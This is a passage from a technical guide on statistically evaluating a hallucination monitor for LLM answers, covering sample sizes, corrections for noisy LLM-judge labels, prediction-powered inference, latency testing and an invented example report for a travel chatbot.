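Running both conditions on the same requests reduces the number, because a request that is hard with the monitor off is usually hard with it on. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the paired version of the formula. It can be written as

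n = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²,

where b is the share of requests on which the monitor removes an error and c is the share on which it introduces one. A monitor that only withholds answers introduces none, so b is 2.5%, c is 0, and n is about 306 requests. With so few requests, only about eight errors would disappear, and the formula's approximation becomes rough. An exact test needs about 320. If a rewriting monitor fixes errors on 3% of requests and introduces them on 0.5%, the net fall is still 2.5 points, but n rises to about 430, and each request needs two labels.

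The benefit of pairing varies. Kotawala compared 40 pairs of language models on a public leaderboard and found that pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15.

Both formulas are valid only if the requests are independent. Answers in one conversation often share a mistake, so 900 answers from 225 conversations carry less information than 900 from separate users. The usual adjustment multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per conversation and ρ is the correlation between them. With four answers per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, the required sample rises from 900 answers to 1,440. Sampling only one answer per user makes this adjustment unnecessary.

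### When the labels contain mistakes

Many operators will want a language model to do the labelling. Suppose this labeller has the error rates from Obeso and colleagues' audit, a recall of 80.6% and a false-positive rate of 15.8%. It would report

reported rate = 0.806 × true rate + 0.158 × (1 − true rate).

When the true error rate is 5%, the labeller reports 19.0%, and when it is 2.5%, the labeller reports 17.4%, so a monitor that halves the errors appears to reduce them by only 8.5%. Detecting this smaller change would take about 8,900 answers in each arm instead of 900.

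Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (r − f),

where r is the labeller's recall and f its false-positive rate. For the unmonitored answers, this gives (19.04 − 15.8) / (80.6 − 15.8) = 5%. The formula assumes that people's labels are right, that r is greater than f, and that both rates hold for the answers being measured. The human-labelled answers used to estimate r and f may contain more errors than live traffic, provided the labeller behaves the same way on both.

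The correction is very sensitive to f when errors are rare. If the operator estimates f from 200 correct answers, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about ±7 percentage points, however many answers the labeller processes, which is too wide to measure a rate of 5%. With this labeller, estimating the rates and correcting would take nearly seven times as many human labels as having people label a random sample. At a 5% error rate, the correction saves human labels only if the labeller is right on at least about 96% of both correct and hallucinated answers.

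*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, shows how to calculate the margin in practice. It compares different reviewers' reports using a classifier with a recall of 61 in 70 and a false-positive rate of 3 in 94. The researchers resampled the papers and the classifier's error rates 10,000 times and applied the formula each time. They had to assume that the error rates held for pairs of human reviewers, because the human-labelled set contained no such pairs.

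A trial of a monitor must also assume that the labeller has the same error rates in both arms. Suppose the monitor's rewrites fix no errors but are written more plainly, and this lowers the labeller's false-positive rate from 15.8% to 14.0%. The labeller then flags 17.3% of the monitored answers, and the formula turns this into an estimated true rate of 2.4%, so the monitor seems to have halved the errors.

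Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this with two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma 3's answers, with an r − f of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. Fiedler recommends reporting r − f for each arm, and the difference between them, with margins of error.

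A judge that makes the same mistakes as the monitor can inflate the measured error reduction. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contain errors and the monitor removes 25. The judge can find only 30 of the 50, including all 25 that the monitor removed. Ignoring false alarms, it counts 30 errors before and 5 after, a reduction of 83% when the true figure is 50%. Its recall falls from 60% of the original errors to 20% of the remaining ones. A judge with a different base model and training data makes this less likely, but only human labels from both arms can show whether it has happened.

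### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to correct the judge's average error without estimating r and f. Suppose the judge flags 19.0% of 10,000 answers. On another 500 random answers, it flags 18.8% and people find errors in 4.8%. The judge's rate is 14 points too high on those 500, so the estimated error rate for the 10,000 is 19.0 − 14.0 = 5.0%.

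A later version, PPI++, starts from the human result and uses the judge only for a small adjustment:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the small sample)

The weight λ is larger for a better judge. For the labeller above, it is about 0.19, so the estimate is 4.8 + 0.19 × 0.2, or 4.84%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. The table uses those formulas to calculate the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for a true error rate of 5% with 500 human labels and 10,000 automatic ones.

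| Method | Judge with 80.6% recall, 15.8% false positives | Judge with 90% recall, 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±1.9 | ±1.9 |
| Correction using r and f | ±5.1 | ±1.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.4 | ±1.4 |
| PPI++ | ±1.8 | ±1.2 |

With the weaker judge, PPI++ barely helps, and the other two methods do worse than ignoring the judge. PPI++ helps more with the better judge, where 500 human labels are about as informative as 1,200 would be without it.

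Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a simple way to predict this. The human labels are worth about

human labels / [1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels / all answers)],

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if it is below 0.2. The two judges in the table have values of 0.13 and 0.61. The operator should improve the judge's prompt on separate answers, because tuning it on the 500 would make it look better than it is.

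Arawjo also simulated a judge that favours long answers, a common bias that matters for monitors that shorten text. In the simulation, a new prompt made a system's feedback plainer and raised its true quality by 1.5 points on a 25-point scale. The judge's scores alone showed no improvement (−0.08). After people labelled 15 items from each version, the corrected estimate was +1.43. Even the 30 labels that Arawjo recommends would be far too few for hallucinations, since 30 answers with a 5% error rate contain only one or two errors.

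People must label a random sample of answers. They can check flagged answers more often than others if the operator sets the proportions beforehand and weights the results to match. Picking more answers after seeing the first results is riskier. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of the method assume a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier results, although some recent ones relax this. The labels must also come from the traffic being measured. If the only labels available come from an older set with a different error rate, the correction using r and f is safer.

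Sometimes the operator only needs to know whether the residual rate is below a limit, such as 5%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into the rate the judge would report at that limit, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty. With the weaker judge and the sample sizes in the table, a 5% limit becomes 19.0%, and the system passes only if the judge reports a rate below 16.3%. A system would need a true error rate of about 0.7% to have an even chance of passing. If the test used the 500 human labels alone, a true error rate of 3.4% would give it the same chance.

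### Testing delay under load

The delay test can use more requests than the labelling, because nobody has to read the answers. With 1,000 requests, the P99 depends on the slowest 10, so 10,000 is a better minimum. In NVIDIA's test, the P95 rose from 0.97 to 1.66 seconds, but the test used 215 conversations, so that result depends on about the 11 slowest.

The operator should replay the requests on the hardware that will run the live service, with the same gaps between requests as in the original traffic. A testing tool that waits for each answer before sending the next request will hide queueing delays.

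The monitored and unmonitored versions should run on the same total hardware. If the monitored version needs an extra GPU, the comparison should either give the unmonitored version one too or count the GPU as a cost. Switching the monitor on and off every few minutes prevents a temporary network problem from affecting only one version. The test should cover normal and peak load, and record the time to first token, the time to the complete answer, and the share of checks that time out. It should also clear stored results between runs, because a repeated request may otherwise reuse them.

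### Repeating the test after a change

A new generator may make different kinds of errors, new documents may be longer or contradict each other, and new users may ask harder questions. Any of these can change the monitor's recall and false-positive rate, so earlier results may no longer hold.

An operator can track the share of flagged answers without labeling any, but cannot tell from the share alone why it changed. A monitor with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 3% flags 5.9% of answers when 5% contain errors. That share rises to 8.7% if the error rate doubles to 10%, or if the false-positive rate doubles to 6%. The operator has to label a fresh sample to find out which happened.

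After a planned change, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a design for detecting changes in a model's behaviour, most of which applies here. The design compares the unchanged model with itself, which should show no difference, and includes a deliberate change that the test should detect. The researchers also fix in advance how small a difference must be to count as no change.

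That last step matters because a small test can miss a serious loss. With 100 hallucinated answers, a recall of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the test could find "no significant difference" even if recall had fallen to 55%.

Scores from different dates are comparable only if the test stayed the same. According to mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, part of the documentation for its AI guardrails library, the dataset version, label definitions, metric, threshold rule and testing software must all match. An operator should record these with every result.

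### An example report

The following report is invented. It describes a monitor on a travel company's help chatbot, which answers from the company's policy pages.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Error | An answer with at least one statement that the supplied pages contradict or do not support |
| Test sample | 2,000 random requests from four weeks, one per user |
| Threshold | Chosen on 1,000 other users' requests, aiming to flag 3% of correct answers |
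| Action | Withhold the answer and transfer the customer to a person |
| Labels | Two people per answer, unaware of the flags, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Hallucinated answers | 60 flagged, 40 not flagged |
| Correct answers | 57 flagged, 1,843 not flagged |
| Next test | At the next change of generator or policy pages, or after three months |

The company labelled 2,000 requests instead of 320 because it also wanted to estimate recall, which requires a sample with enough errors. The greedy and cautious-prompt conditions needed another 3,890 labels.

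| Condition | Answers shown | Errors shown | Residual rate | Coverage | Useful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor off | 2,000 | 100 | 5.0% | 100% | 1,760 |
| Monitor on | 1,883 | 40 | 2.1% | 94% | 1,710 |
| Random withholding, expected | 1,883 | 94 | 5.0% | 94% | 1,657 |
| Longest answers withheld | 1,883 | 86 | 4.6% | 94% | 1,670 |
| Greedy decoding | 2,000 | 92 | 4.6% | 100% | 1,765 |
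| Cautious prompt | 1,890 | 74 | 3.9% | 95% | 1,690 |

The company measured delay with 10,000 requests for each condition and load, on the same four GPUs. The system holds each answer back until the check is complete.

| Delay in seconds | Off, normal load | On, normal load | Off, peak load | On, peak load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text, P50 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| Complete answer, P50 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
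| Complete answer, P95 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| Complete answer, P99 | 8.2 | 8.6 | 10.4 | 12.9 |

At peak load, 0.4% of checks timed out. The system withholds those answers too, which lowers coverage at peak from 94.2% to about 93.8%.

The monitor reduced the error rate from 5.0% (95% interval 4.1–6.0%) to 2.1% (1.6–2.9%), a fall of 58%. It lost 50 of 1,760 useful answers, and customers typically waited 3.2 seconds longer for the first text at normal load. The cautious prompt lost 70 useful answers and left nearly twice as many errors as the monitor, but it let customers start reading at once. The company decided to use the monitor for questions about refunds and visas, where a wrong answer is expensive, and to switch the whole chatbot to greedy decoding.
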